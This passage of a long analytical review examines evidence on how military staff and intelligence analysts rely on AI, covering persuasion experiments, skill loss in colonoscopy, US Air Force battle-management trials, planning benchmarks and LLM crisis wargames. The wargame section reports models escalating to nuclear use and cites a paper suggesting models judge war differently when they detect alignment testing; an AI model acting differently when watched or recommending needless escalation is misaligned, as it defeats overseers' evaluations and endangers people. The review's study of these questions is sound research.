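There is less evidence on the effect of accountability, which officials often rely on when they promise that a person will remain responsible. The West Point experiment does not show how officers would behave if they had to answer for a mistake, because the cadets earned course credit for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Accountability might make an officer check more carefully, but it might also make her follow the machine, because "I accepted the system's recommendation"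 may be easier to defend after a disaster than "I overruled it". The effect probably depends on whether her superiors ask what she checked or only ask why she disagreed with the software, which would give her a reason to agree with it.

### The persuasiveness of machine text

An analyst can spend much longer talking with an LLM than the few seconds the cadets spent on a recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive such exchanges can be, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, an AI or a human tried to change a participant's opinion on a British policy issue, and participants were not told which they were talking to.

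The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could earn cash bonuses. Forty-three of them came back after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and they still lost.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation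 to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

An LLM can add twenty plausible supporting points to an intelligence assessment in seconds, and an analyst who has checked only two of them may still be convinced by the number of points. An agency could limit the length of machine-written drafts, or require the model to give its three strongest pieces of evidence and the strongest counter-evidence. The experiment with shorter, slower replies suggests that such limits would make the model less persuasive, but it did not test whether they would help people reach the right answer.

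Analysts may also be harder to persuade than the online volunteers in these experiments. They are trained to weigh sources, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, whereas a headquarters would normally ask for a neutral summary. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would be more reassuring in an election campaign than in a headquarters, where a general who must decide tonight whether to move his reserve will act while the effect is strongest.

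### Measured loss of skill

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video, much as Maven puts boxes around suspected targets. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, to see how well they did in the procedures they still performed without it.

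*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months after, the figure was 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). At the new rate, the doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause.

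The decline may have other causes, because the researchers did not assign procedures at random and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The decline remained after they adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the finding as an early signal and reports no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

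A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

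| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, which is about what one would expect if the software had no lasting effect. But the trial was not precise enough to rule out a modest loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

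Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some procedures when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss of skill may therefore be a temporary change of habit that disappears once doctors stop using the software. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software's box to appear may search less actively during an occasional procedure without it, then recover the old habit after weeks of working unaided.

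The Polish result is more relevant to an intelligence section that loses its software to jamming. Its analysts would suddenly lose a tool they used every day, and their first few hours without it would matter most. Most of the Norwegian doctors performed dozens of procedures in the final phase, and some performed more than 200, so a poor first week might not show in the average.

The colonoscopy results apply best to imagery analysts, who also search images for small objects. An all-source analyst's main skill is weighing conflicting reports, and neither study measured anything like it. That skill may fade more slowly than a habit of searching, or it may fade unnoticed because it often takes months to learn whether the analyst was right.

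These studies also don't show what happens to beginners who have never worked without the software. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. They gained about seventeen months of experience between the first and last phases, so an unchanged score could mean that the software had kept them from improving. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 procedures, so these doctors may have had little room to improve.

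An intelligence agency could measure skill loss among its own imagery analysts more cleanly than either hospital study did. Every week, it could switch off the software's detection boxes for a small random sample of images and record what the analysts find. Random selection would make the assisted and unassisted images comparable, and including images with known contents would reveal objects that both the analysts and the software had missed. To learn how the software affects beginners, the agency would have to train some recruits without it for their first year and compare them with recruits who had it from the start.

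## Tests of machine assessments and plans against human ones

How far an analyst should rely on a machine depends on how well its work compares with hers. For military planning, officials most often quote the comparison from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Software teams, most of them from companies the Air Force does not name, build tools for one small part of the job of an air battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons during an operation. Battle managers then work through simulated problems with and without the tools.

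### The DASH experiments

The first sprint covered decisions about what to do with a given unit or object, such as striking an enemy target or refuelling a friendly plane. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that American and Canadian staff ran one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force said that the tools sped up decisions sevenfold and tripled the number of valid solutions, and that machine errors were "on par with human error". But the staff had practised on the first scenario before they got the tools, which may explain some of the improvement. Having half the crews start with AI would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

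In DASH-2, held in July 2025, battle managers had to choose the best available weapon for a known target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times faster per option. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, claimed only a sixteenfold gain, so the two officers were presumably measuring different things.

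Ohlund also said that two companies' tools had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A crew could not read some 300 solutions per problem during a battle, so it would depend on the software's ranking. He said the tools made errors at about the same rate as humans. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and he thought a single fix would have raised the share above 90%. If 70% of a tool's 300 options were valid, about 90 would be unworkable, which would matter little if they were all ranked at the bottom but a great deal if one were ranked first. The Air Force's figures cover the tools' whole output and do not include how often the first-ranked option was valid.

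The mistakes were subtle. In Claude's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor even though the sky was cloudy. An officer who knows the weapon would notice this at once, but one who has come to rely on the software for such details might not.

DASH-3 followed in September. This time the tools had to combine several actions into one plan, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling, surveillance and cyber support it needs. Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs reports the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

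The 97% is the best tool's result, while the 48% describes the human participants in general. It is reasonable to look at the best tool, since the Air Force would naturally buy that one, but some of its lead over the others may have been luck, in which case it would probably do a little worse in a second trial. The company behind the tool also helped it by standardising all the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written material into a form the software could use, as Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

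The human participants were working outside their training. Ohlund's team deliberately gave them problems that combined air, space, sea and electronic warfare, under severe time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. For security reasons, the participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The people and the tools both received about 20 pages of briefing material in advance, which people often forgot or misremembered, while the best tools retained everything.

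A well-staffed headquarters with a specialist for each field would probably do better than 48%, but a tired staff on the first night of a war, also facing unfamiliar problems, might not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can help people who have too much new material to absorb, but weaker evidence that it plans better than experienced officers in their own field.

### What made a plan "viable"

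Henley's account does not define "viable" or "tactically valid", name the graders or give the number of plans they graded. The graders might have looked for what Army doctrine requires of a course of action, which is that it be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in its balance of cost and risk against advantage, and suitable for achieving the objective. A grader can check feasibility with a list of aircraft ranges and fuel loads. Acceptability is harder to check because two competent generals may disagree about how many aircraft a target is worth. If the graders mostly checked feasibility, the software's reliable recall of figures such as fuel loads gave it an advantage that it would not have on questions of risk.

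The treatment of weather also makes the 97% hard to interpret. Henley writes that the simulation could not fully include weather, so human operators announced its effects, such as an airfield closure. Ohlund told her that weather was not a primary focus. Yet SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* cites Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosts the experiment, in reporting that incorporating weather data was a key focus. If Henley's account is right, the high score does not show that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2.

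Even a tool that is right 97% of the time needs checking if it produces long lists. If errors are independent, a list of ten options has about a 26% chance of containing at least one that would not work. Three human options, each with a 48% chance of being viable, have about an 86% chance of including at least one viable option. A staff that can tell its good plans from its bad ones therefore has a much better than 48% chance of choosing a viable one. Errors in the same list tend to share causes, so the 26% and 86% figures are rough.

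First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This is compatible with the 97%, since a workable plan can still need improvement. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of the functions in one experiment, called MASH. One tool identified units and objects, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. A battle manager said that his team could finish five or six tasks in the time that one used to take. Analysts were still working on the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) appeared, and Ohlund spoke about speed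 and the number of viable options but gave no error rate. The error rate matters more when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and a mistake in any of them spoils the plan, about 91% of plans will be free of such mistakes. If each tool is right 90% of the time, that share falls to about 73%.

ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later DASH event in which a Space Force officer led a crew and data were collected on operators' workload. Such data could show whether operators have enough attention left to check the software's plans, which would be at least as useful to a commander as another measurement of speed.

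### COA-GPT and its successors

An earlier test had a clearer scoring rule but simulated a much simpler conflict. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) had a version of GPT-4 plan an attack across a river with four bridges in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each unit that retreated across a bridge or was lost.

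Goecks and Waytowich ran 50 simulations for each version of the system and compared them with 15 games by one human expert. The best version scored 3.4% lower than the expert on average. That version had first received feedback from a person, which included a good deal of tactical advice, such as an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The system also lost more of its own units than the expert did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert could react throughout the game.

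The scripted enemy moved to fixed positions, patrolled a set route and fired at whatever came within range. A real commander would blow up a bridge or move his reserve once he saw the attack coming. The scoring rule also left out fuel, ammunition and civilians, and treated losing a friendly unit as a fair exchange for destroying an enemy one. The test showed in 2024 that a general-purpose LLM could, in seconds, write orders good enough for a simple game. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current models.

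Later work has added better interfaces and larger designs, including the army's version of COA-GPT that lets officers draw on a map. Park and colleagues list several such systems but report no trial of their own proposal for automated planning. In a useful successor to the StarCraft test, current models and several experienced planners would take turns playing the same side against a human opponent who tries to deceive them.

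### Can a model say what the problem is?

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of mission analysis, the step before a staff develops options. It covers 20 LLMs, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Most of the researchers work for the defence supplier Scale AI. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items in total for ten crises.

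In one scenario, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while the president also wants a plan for regime change, which he has not yet approved. A brief passes one of the items if it points out the tension between the two tasks and says they must be kept apart. It fails if it makes regime change part of the protective mission, which would support the adversaries' claim that the operation is a pretext for invasion.

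The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models, results varied greatly with the part of the brief:

| What the brief had to supply | Share of items passed |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force may do | 72% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Analysis of forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

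Models passed 58% of the items whose answer was in a single document, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that required an inference. LLMs therefore seem much better at extracting what a text contains than at working out what follows from it. In the example of the brigade in the woods, a model would probably list the division's tasks correctly but might well miss the possibility that the enemy has a second set of bridging equipment.

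At least 60% of the failures were omissions, which a busy general is unlikely to notice in a fluent brief. The briefs also contained three to five of the specific mistakes the experts listed, such as treating an uncertain attribution as fact, and about two of these were critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but ranked only fifth for coverage. A headquarters may therefore have to choose between a model that leaves out less and one that makes fewer errors.

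Another model, GPT-5.6, graded the items using the experts' list. To check its grading, four qualified planners graded a sample of the same items. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the AI as a fifth grader changed this only to 0.41, so the AI disagreed with the planners about as much as they disagreed with each other. This supports using the AI as a grader, but the planners' disagreement also shows that qualified people often differ over whether a brief has met a requirement. Human umpires in wargames have long ruled on such questions, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using their practices to improve grading by AI.

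The most important omission is a human comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask staff officers to write briefs from the same documents, so readers cannot tell from the 62% whether the best model is better or worse than a human staff. Officers with a word limit and a deadline would miss things too. A staff college could make this comparison in a few days by giving its students the same documents and mixing their briefs with the models' before grading. It could also test students working with a model, which is closer to how a headquarters would use one.

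### Forecasting tournaments and surprise attacks

Forecasting is a fairer test, because people and machines can answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. In the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, entrants give probabilities for events in politics, economics and other fields. The best AI system came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI won in 2026. A leader who wants the odds on an election or a ceasefire should take such systems seriously.

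Part of the machines' advantage may come from updating many forecasts often. A tournament adds up scores over many questions, and software can read the news and revise every forecast each morning, while most human entrants have jobs that limit their time. Frequent updating is also useful to an intelligence agency, whose analysts cannot revisit a thousand old judgements every day. But a tournament win does not show that the AI would beat a good analyst who spends a week on one question.

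Warning of a surprise attack differs from a forecasting tournament, where the organisers write the question, set a deadline and decide what will count as a yes. Much of the work in warning is thinking of the question. An agency that asks each morning whether an enemy brigade will cross a river may never ask whether the brigade is there to draw attention away from a landing on the coast.

Forecasting tournaments also differ from warning of a surprise attack in the evidence available. Most tournament questions are about events that journalists, officials and other forecasters discuss in public, where an AI can draw on what they say. The signs of a surprise attack are mostly secret, and the attacker has arranged some of them to mislead. Before Egypt crossed the Suez Canal in 1973, it had repeatedly mobilised and held exercises without attacking, and it presented its final preparations as another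 exercise. A system that learned from the earlier cases would have become more confident that no attack was coming. Israel's human analysts made the same mistake, so the difficulty is not limited to machines.

Rare events also make average scores a poor measure of warning. Suppose an enemy attacks on one day in a year, and two forecasters give a daily probability of attack. The first always says 0.3%. The second says 60% on the day of the attack, 40% on ten other days that prove to be false alarms, and 0.3% on the rest. The first forecaster's average Brier score is about 0.0027 and the second's is about 0.0048. A lower score is better, so the forecaster who never gave a warning comes out ahead, although a general who could easily put troops on alert would much prefer the second.

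An agency could test warning more directly by taking the secret reports from past crises, removing what analysts learned later, and asking both people and models for a judgement at each stage. The test would have to include many crises in which no attack came, and use cases that the model could not recognise, because an LLM trained on histories of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war already has information about the outcome.

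### Crisis wargames

Simulated crises test a model's choices when no answer is clearly correct. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five LLMs play the governments of eight invented countries. All five escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No people played the same game, so the study could not show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been.

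*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared LLMs with 214 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. The LLMs then simulated the teams' decisions. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices significantly. Their choices also depended on whether researchers asked them to decide for the team directly or to simulate a discussion first. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

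Those models are obsolete, but newer ones raise the same concern. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

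Payne's games had no human players either. People also take risks in games that they would avoid in office, and a model may treat a crisis simulation as a contest to win. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an LLM would recommend nuclear use to a real president. They do show that a deadline can reverse a model's behaviour. A staff that tested a model on problems without a deadline could get very different advice from it with an hour left to decide.

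Testing a model may itself change how it assesses the use of force. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, a 2026 paper, appears from its title to have found this. If models behave differently when they can tell that their values are being examined, the restraint they show in a laboratory is weak evidence of how they would behave in a military headquarters.

Park and colleagues cite recent crisis simulations as evidence that LLMs can generate strategic responses and evaluate escalation under uncertainty. The models in these simulations do produce elaborate strategic reasoning, but this does not establish that their advice is good. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth found in 2024 that the same model, asked repeatedly to advise on the same crisis in its own words, could recommend substantially different actions each time. If a current model recommended a blockade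 in six runs out of ten and an air strike in the other four, a general who asked once would see only one confident answer. Repeated runs would show him how often the recommendation changed.

### A good average and an unusual case

Suppose a tool that assesses enemy intentions has been right in 90% of 1,000 past cases. In 950 of them the enemy was doing something routine, and the tool was right 93% of the time. In the other 50 the enemy was trying to deceive, and the tool was right only 30% of the time. A general who knows only the average will have 90% confidence in the tool's assessment of an enemy brigade. If he has good reason to think the brigade's commander is deceiving him, his confidence should be 30%. If he thinks deception is as likely as not, it should be about 62%.

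He may still be right to use the tool. If his analysts detect deception in only 20% of such cases, a tool that detects it in 30% is better, although he should not commit his reserve on the basis of either. The tool has to be compared with people on the same kind of case, and few published tests allow this. DASH-3 included human planners but does not report results by type of problem. MA-Bench does, but it included no human planners.

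Unusual cases are also scarce, so even a perfect record in them proves little. If a tool has detected all 20 deceptions it has encountered, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 detections without a failure, the upper limit would fall to about 1%, but no army has records of 300 comparable deceptions. Armies could stage them in exercises, provided the officers playing the enemy were free to invent tricks that the developers had not seen.

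A good average score is most useful when new cases come from the same mix as past ones. Weather forecasters can roughly count on this, because the weather does not change in response to their forecasts. But an enemy who learns that a tool counts fuel trucks well but tends to misidentify rehearsals as attacks can keep rehearsing until the general ignores the tool's warnings.

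## Surveys and interviews with analysts and officers

Tests seldom show how well a tool will do on the case at hand, so leaders have to judge how far to trust it. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how senior officials in Britain do this. It was written for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, and commissioned by the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces all-source assessments for the government, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications.

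### What British officials wanted to know

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the CETaS researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from different departments and agencies discussed a fictional crisis over election security. The officials received made-up results from an AI classifier, software that sorts items into categories. Hughes and colleagues describe the 16 only as senior officials, so the group may not have included any ministers.

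The officials examined the AI's results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uneasy about a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret and wanted other sources to confirm its findings. A minority also asked how developers had trained and evaluated the model and where agencies had used it before.

Respondents had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to explain them. They would investigate on the basis of its results, but would not take high-stakes action on those results alone. In the armoured brigade example, they would probably accept that fuel trucks had arrived but doubt the AI's explanation of why. The tests of mission analysis support this distinction, since LLMs did much better at extracting facts than at drawing inferences.

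The officials' understanding of the model's uncertainty varied widely. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and the others could not follow parts of it. One official, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Another would not base a policy decision on the model's output without first discussing the model with an expert. The officials considered a technical expert in the room essential. An expert can help, but an official who cannot follow the explanation is then relying on the expert instead of the machine.

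The people who write assessments had planned to tell their readers much less. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. Interviewees generally agreed that most finished assessments need only mention that AI had contributed, because the analyst would already have allowed for the model's errors. One warned that details about a tool might lead readers to give it too much weight.

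As a compromise, Hughes and colleagues suggest that the analyst see the model's error rates and the origin of its training data, reduce them to two measures, accuracy and consistency, and combine these into one confidence rating. That rating would influence whether the analyst wrote "likely" or "highly likely", and readers could ask for the technical details.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose it searches 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are foreign-run. It finds 95 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 accounts. It has classified 95% of the accounts correctly, yet only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right. A minister who hears "95% accurate" may order action against people who are mostly innocent. The analyst has to know that the decision depends on the 16% figure, and the minister has to understand her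 explanation. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence to Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled with statistics and graphs.

The 16 officials may also have been more careful than usual. They knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge can change behaviour, and the exercise drew their attention to the AI. A busy official would probably ask fewer questions about a line mentioning that a model had contributed. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as AI becomes familiar, which would be complacent unless the systems had also built up a good record.

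### Officers rating invented systems

Other surveys have focused on military officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a conjoint experiment he ran in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many of the country's future generals and admirals.

In a conjoint experiment, people rate invented options whose features vary at random. Each officer read about nine AI systems and rated their trust in each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The systems differed in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of human control, number of civilians harmed and number of soldiers saved. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could compare all the highly precise systems with all the less precise ones and expect the other differences to roughly cancel out. The method also makes it harder for officers to give the answer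 that sounds most respectable, since several features change at once.

He published the effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Converted back to the five-point scale, the main ones are:

| Change in the invented system | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −1.2 points |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.4 |
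| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.3 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.2 |

Officers' trust did not depend noticeably on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it. They trusted systems under American regulation almost as much as those under international regulation, which Lushenko emphasises, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also trusted shared control more than fully manual operation, so trust did not simply increase with human control.

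One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." This is a clear example of algorithm aversion, but the average answers were milder. Systems with maximum precision scored about 3.8 and fully autonomous ones about 3.4, both above the neutral score of 3. Even the systems that caused the most civilian casualties scored 2.9, just below neutral.

In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, his account of the survey for a wider audience, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings. He chose the two colleges for convenience and says the sample does not represent the American armed forces.

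Officers in Lushenko's survey trusted better systems more, which looks like calibrated reliance, but they were told how precise each system was and how many people it would harm. An officer at a headquarters has to estimate these things, and a reassuring description can mislead him, as it did the West Point cadets. The results show which qualities officers want in a system, but not whether they could tell if a system had them.

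The survey covered "a new AI-enabled military technology" that the army uses against an equally strong enemy, not software that assesses enemy intentions or ranks courses of action, so its findings apply less to the war room than the title suggests. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, citing a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors. He invites researchers who disagree to test decisions about deterrence or ending a war. One reason to disagree is that the British officials in the CETaS exercise trusted AI much more to detect events than to explain them. Officers might likewise trust a precise reconnaissance drone but distrust an LLM's assessment of an enemy general's thinking.

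Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve AI that they do not trust. In a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko attributes this to senior leaders who keep telling officers that AI will change warfare and that they need it to stay ahead of their adversaries. An officer who privately doubts a tool may check its output carefully, or may pass it on without comment because his superiors want him to use it, and a survey of trust would not distinguish between these cases.

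### Younger officers in training

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow discuss the cadets' views in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024).

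The cadets' tolerance of error may not be over-reliance, because a commander could reasonably accept more mistakes for a better chance of winning. But few cadets are likely to have had to answer for a mistaken strike, and doing so may change their views. In the podcast, Sparrow warns against deferring to young people because they grew up with computers. People who are used to a technology may understand it better, or they may have stopped noticing its flaws. Adam Henschke, also a philosopher, adds that people's trust in a system does not show whether the system deserves it.

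According to Defense One (2026), 87.7% of the West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested saw strong benefits in AI, compared with 72.5% of the public, and 79.5% called it exciting, compared with 61.6%. About twice as many cadets as members of the public also worried about its dangerous consequences. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, so asking staff whether they find AI exciting would be a poor way for a commander to predict who will accept a wrong label.

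### Fears about jobs and skills

Sasha Muth, deputy director of human development at NGA, the imagery agency, told a conference in April 2026 that there was "a lot of fear" among employees that their jobs were going away. She did not say how many people were afraid. CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top* adds that the agency was reconsidering the qualifications it requires for entry-level jobs. The agency had lost staff the year before in the government's efficiency drive, which may explain some of the anxiety.

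Muth's "biggest fear" was that NGA would lose much of its expertise within five years. The longer quotation in DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026) shows that she meant personnel specialists, who learn their work through tasks the agency is now automating. The same could happen to imagery analysts, but her remark is a prediction about personnel work, not a report that analysts have lost skills.

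Her superior, Jay Harless, said NGA would never use AI for some tasks, such as final assessments and decisions. But the agency already circulates intelligence products without any human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with his statement unless it does not count them as assessments. That distinction would matter little to a general who acts on a machine-made report of missiles leaving their garrison.

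David Guthrie, writing on the Australian Army's website, explicitly sets aside job displacement to focus on his greater worry, dependence on AI. He argues that the "productive struggle" of solving a problem teaches officers to reason, question evidence and tolerate uncertainty. If AI frames the problem and produces the options, he says, staff become "validators rather than thinkers". He does not reject the tools, but he wants the armed forces to train and defend independent thinking as carefully as they protect their troops. His evidence that relying on AI weakens people's thinking comes from studies of essay-writing and children's learning, which may be a poor guide to its effect on experienced planners.

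Debora Pfaff, who teaches at America's National Intelligence University, argues in the journal *Studies in Intelligence* (CIA, 2026) that writing with AI may reduce the exchanges in which senior analysts teach junior ones how to think about a problem. Suppose a beginner used to bring her mentor three rough drafts, and he questioned her about her evidence each time. If she now brings one polished draft, he may correct a sentence and never learn that she misunderstood the evidence. An agency could check for this by counting the drafts and comments that pass between senior and junior analysts. Pfaff also fears that busy analysts will accept confident machine text uncritically and drift towards the most common interpretation, and she recommends changes in their methods and training.

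Philip Baxter teaches intelligence analysis at James Madison University. He writes in an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, that heavy use of AI will weaken analysts' rigour even if the algorithms keep improving. He still thinks agencies must adopt the tools because other countries will. A former American deputy assistant secretary of defence also warns, in Just Security, that regular use of generative AI may erode the skills on which national security depends. Both writers have relevant experience, but they offer arguments rather than measurements like those in the colonoscopy studies.

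### Accounts of better work

The CETaS interviewees worried more about what analysts miss without AI. They said that deadlines force them to search only the sources that seem most relevant, and that they underuse open-source material. They wanted AI to widen the search, flag anomalies in a source's reporting and generate counterarguments to their conclusions. One warned that failing to use such tools could lead to an intelligence failure. An analyst who used AI this way might think harder, because she would have more evidence to explain and counterarguments to answer. But most of these were suggestions for future use, so they are no firmer as evidence than the predictions of skill loss.

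Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA told Defense One that he and his AI agent go back and forth to think through a problem, and that he is starting to use it to help predict events as well as to understand the past. He finds this valuable, and it may well improve his work. But people are poor judges of whether it does, because a conversation can make a forecast feel clearer without making it more accurate. Baker could test this by writing down his forecast before and after each conversation and scoring both when the outcome is known.

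### Who can speak freely

Serving analysts can rarely discuss mistakes in classified assessments, and junior analysts who publicly criticise software their agency favours may harm their careers. Most named testimony therefore comes from managers, who have a policy to defend, or from academics and former officials, who are freer to criticise but may not have used the latest classified tools. Anonymity helps, and Hughes and colleagues do not name their interviewees, while Lushenko removed identifying details from his data. Even so, some of the CETaS interviewees worked for the bodies that commissioned the study, and some of Lushenko's respondents were students at the college where he teaches.

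Few of the people in these studies can have used such tools to command in a major war. Lushenko and the CETaS researchers had finished collecting their data by January 2024, two years before the Iran war, and the cadets were not yet officers. Researchers could learn more from the staff who used Maven against Iran by asking them, anonymously, how often they rejected a recommendation, and comparing their answers with the system's records. If staff remember rejecting one recommendation in ten and the records show one in a hundred, commanders should not rely on their staff's accounts of how carefully they check.

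## Case reports: what happened when forces leaned on machines

After a disaster, investigators and journalists can sometimes uncover records and private doubts that a survey would miss. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, comes closest to a case of human analysts being displaced before a disaster. It shifted its staff from language experts towards engineers in the years before 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

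### Unit 8200 before 7 October

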